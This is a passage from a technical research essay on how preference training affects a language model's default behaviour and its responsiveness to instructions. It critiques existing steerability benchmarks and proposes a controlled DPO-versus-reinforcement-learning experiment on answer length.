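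Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measure how a model's choice changes when the facts of a case change, such as when the hostages in one dilemma become "your family". Their contextual preference shift is the change in the probability that the model breaks a moral rule, averaged over three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repeats. Averaging is a good way to reduce the effect of the question's wording on the result. Across 22 models, most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points.

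They also report that a model's sensitivity doesn't depend on how strictly it follows the rule in the original case. This is evidence that a model's default and its response to changes in the case can vary separately, but the result depends on the scale used to measure sensitivity. A rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81 in log-odds, while a rise from 45% to 55% is only 0.40. So when models shift by the same number of percentage points, the strict ones are more sensitive in log-odds. Responding to the facts of a case is also not quite the same as obeying an instruction.

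Counting how often the preferred answer changes loses even more information. By Dierking and colleagues' pass mark for steerability, a question fails whenever $|D| > S/2$. The model before training passes. The shifted and weakened models both have $D=3$ and fail, since $S/2$ is 2 for the shifted model and 0.5 for the weakened one. The near-total loss of steerability after SFT is therefore compatible with either an unchanged $S$ or a much smaller one. Sauter and Schirmer's flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's choice probability crosses 50%, has the same weakness. The probabilities behind the steerability scores would be enough to calculate $D$ and $S$ for every checkpoint that still puts most of its probability on the two letters.

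Stress tests of system prompts come closer to measuring what developers worry about. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that text". Every model did reasonably well with a few rules, but its pass rate approached zero as the number grew. The difficulty is realistic, since the prompts they collected from public assistants averaged 5.1 rules each. But the rules don't oppose anything the models learned to prefer, so the test measures how well a model keeps track of many instructions more than whether a learned default overrides an instruction. Each pass rate also comes from 100 trials, which gives only about an even chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80%.

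Their other benchmark, RealGuardrails, has 239 handwritten cases in which the user's message either fits the system prompt or conflicts with it. In one, the system prompt is for writing sales emails, and the user asks for help cancelling a TV subscription. Both kinds of case matter because a model that refused everything would pass many of the conflicting ones. But the pass rates don't show what the model would have done under the opposite system prompt. A model that keeps to sales emails because it was told to gets the same score as one that would do so anyway. Running each case again with a system prompt that permits the request would distinguish the two.

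### Looking inside the model

A developer with access to the weights can also compare activations before and after training, on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues, tested whether a GPT-5 agent could use this comparison to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent received tokens and steered texts derived from the activation differences, and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the general subject for 91% of the 33 models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

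This makes activation differences a good way to look for a preference that nobody thought to test. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that no such preference exists, because fine-tuning in the style of ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject when half of the training data was unrelated text. Preference data for an assistant usually cover many subjects, so a shift toward long answers might not show up. We also can't infer anything about $S$ from an average shift.

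### Forced choice and free answers

Many of these tests make the model choose between two options, which takes little compute and gives an exact probability for each option. But people seldom ask a chatbot to reply with a single letter, and the results can be very different when the model writes open-ended replies.

On the seven-point scale for free text, the models that Dierking and colleagues trained with SFT ended training with scores of 6.59 for complying with instructions to take the trained side and 5.12 for complying with instructions to take the other side. On a single scale where higher numbers are closer to the trained side, these scores become positions of 6.59 and 2.88, compared with 6.28 and 1.72 before training. The midpoint, which corresponds to $D$, rose from 4.00 to 4.74, and the distance between the two positions, which corresponds to $S$, shrank from 4.56 to 3.71. By this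 measure, the models kept about four fifths of their response to instructions, while the forced-choice score fell almost to zero.

The neutral default rose from 4.00 to 6.09, moving much further than the midpoint. In the worked example the two would move together, so these models seem to have learned a preference that applies mainly when nobody states one, which is roughly what a developer would want from a default. The figures are only approximate, because the ratings have a ceiling at 7 and, like percentages, compress differences near the ends. Testing both formats with and without the training prompt would show how much of the gap between them comes from the format and how much from the wording of the prompts.

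Forcing a choice can also create a preference where there was hardly any. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and let them reply that it depends or that both matter equally. The models gave a neutral reply between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of values with its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value every time and about 0.7 when it could stay neutral about values. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many, because too few decisive answers remained.

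A test of instructions should therefore allow a third outcome and report how often it occurs. Suppose a model gives 45 long, 45 short and 10 medium answers before training, and 9 long, 1 short and 90 medium ones afterwards. The model has mostly learned to write medium answers, but the log-odds of long over short have risen from 0 to 2.2, which would look like a strong new preference for length if the test left out the medium answers.

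Free-form answers need a judge, whose errors add noise and sometimes bias. Length is easy to judge because a program can count words against a threshold set in advance. For vaguer properties, Mu and colleagues wrote a separate grading prompt for each system prompt and agreed with 94% of the 134 verdicts they checked by hand. Switching between scoring written answers and comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels can reverse a small result, as it did in Choi's product-search task, so a change that appears in only one format is weak evidence that the model changed.

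### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of the experiments described so far fully separates the effect of a fixed prompt from the effect of one-sided labels. An experiment could separate them by varying both while keeping the same questions and the same pairs of long and short answers. All the training prompts would share one system prompt. Half of the training sets would use only that system prompt, and the other half would add an instruction to be detailed or brief, in many different wordings.

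The labels would either always favour the long answer or follow the instruction. The remaining set has no instructions, so its labels would be copied from the set where they follow the instructions, and the instructions would be removed from the prompts. Half of its comparisons would then favour the long answer and half the short one, with nothing in the prompts to explain the difference.

| Prompts | Labels | $D$ with the training prompt | $D$ without it | $S$ |
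|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Favour long answers | 3 | 0 to 3 | 4 |
| Fixed | Split evenly | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Varied instructions | Favour long answers | 3 | 0 to 3 | 4 |
| Varied instructions | Follow the instruction | 0 | 0 | 10 |

(These are the results in the worked example at the optimum, starting from $D=0$ and $S=4$, with a reward gap of 0.3 and $\beta=0.1$.)

$S$ doesn't fall in any row, even when the labels contradict half of the instructions. The penalized objective raises the log-odds by the same amount under "be brief" as under "be detailed", so the difference between the two log-odds doesn't change. If $S$ fell in a real model, something missing from the worked example would have to be the cause.

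The three views predict different results for the set with a fixed prompt and labels that favour long answers. If training shifts the default everywhere, $D$ should be close to 3 even without the training prompt. Dierking and colleagues' stronger claim, that the response itself weakens, also requires $S$ to drop below 4. If the fixed prompt becomes a trigger, $D$ should be near 0 and $S$ should be intact without the prompt, though $S$ may be lower with it. If instruction following survives, $S$ should stay at 4 or above with or without the prompt, whatever happens to $D$.

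The set with a fixed prompt and evenly split labels most clearly tests whether fixed prompts themselves do harm. Its labels favor neither kind of answer, so if $S$ falls, the missing instructions are probably the cause. If $S$ falls only when the labels are one-sided, the labels are the cause, and a developer could keep the fixed prompt and balance the data. A rise in $S$ when the labels follow the instructions is consistent with all three views, so that set mainly confirms that the training works.

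The experiment needs both DPO and reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence about triggers comes from SFT, and Tan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning remains an open question after their inoculation experiments. The two methods should also behave differently when the labels favour long answers even under the instruction "be brief". In the worked example, DPO updates the model equally strongly under both instructions, and $S$ stays at 4. Reinforcement learning updates the model most strongly where it is least certain, which soon means on the "be brief" prompts. $S$ then dips to about 3 before returning to 4, so a run that stops early would show a drop that longer training would have reversed.

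For a fair test, the reward model should learn from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and the KL penalty should cover everything the model writes. The same $\beta$ can produce different amounts of change under the two methods, so it makes sense to compare $S$ at checkpoints where $D$ is equal. The experiment takes 40 runs, with five seeds for each combination of the four training sets and two methods. Some seeds should favour short answers instead of long ones, in case one direction is easier to learn.

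One more training set would bring the experiment closer to how developers build assistants. It would keep the fixed prompt and one-sided labels for 95% of the comparisons, and the labels in the other 5% would follow an instruction. Real preference data usually contain some comparisons of this second kind, so supporters of the third view expect a small share to preserve the model's sensitivity to instructions. If $S$ holds at 5% but falls at zero, they are right about most assistants, and Dierking and colleagues are right about the data that would make an assistant lose that sensitivity. If $S$ also falls at 5%, many datasets now in use probably contain too few such comparisons.
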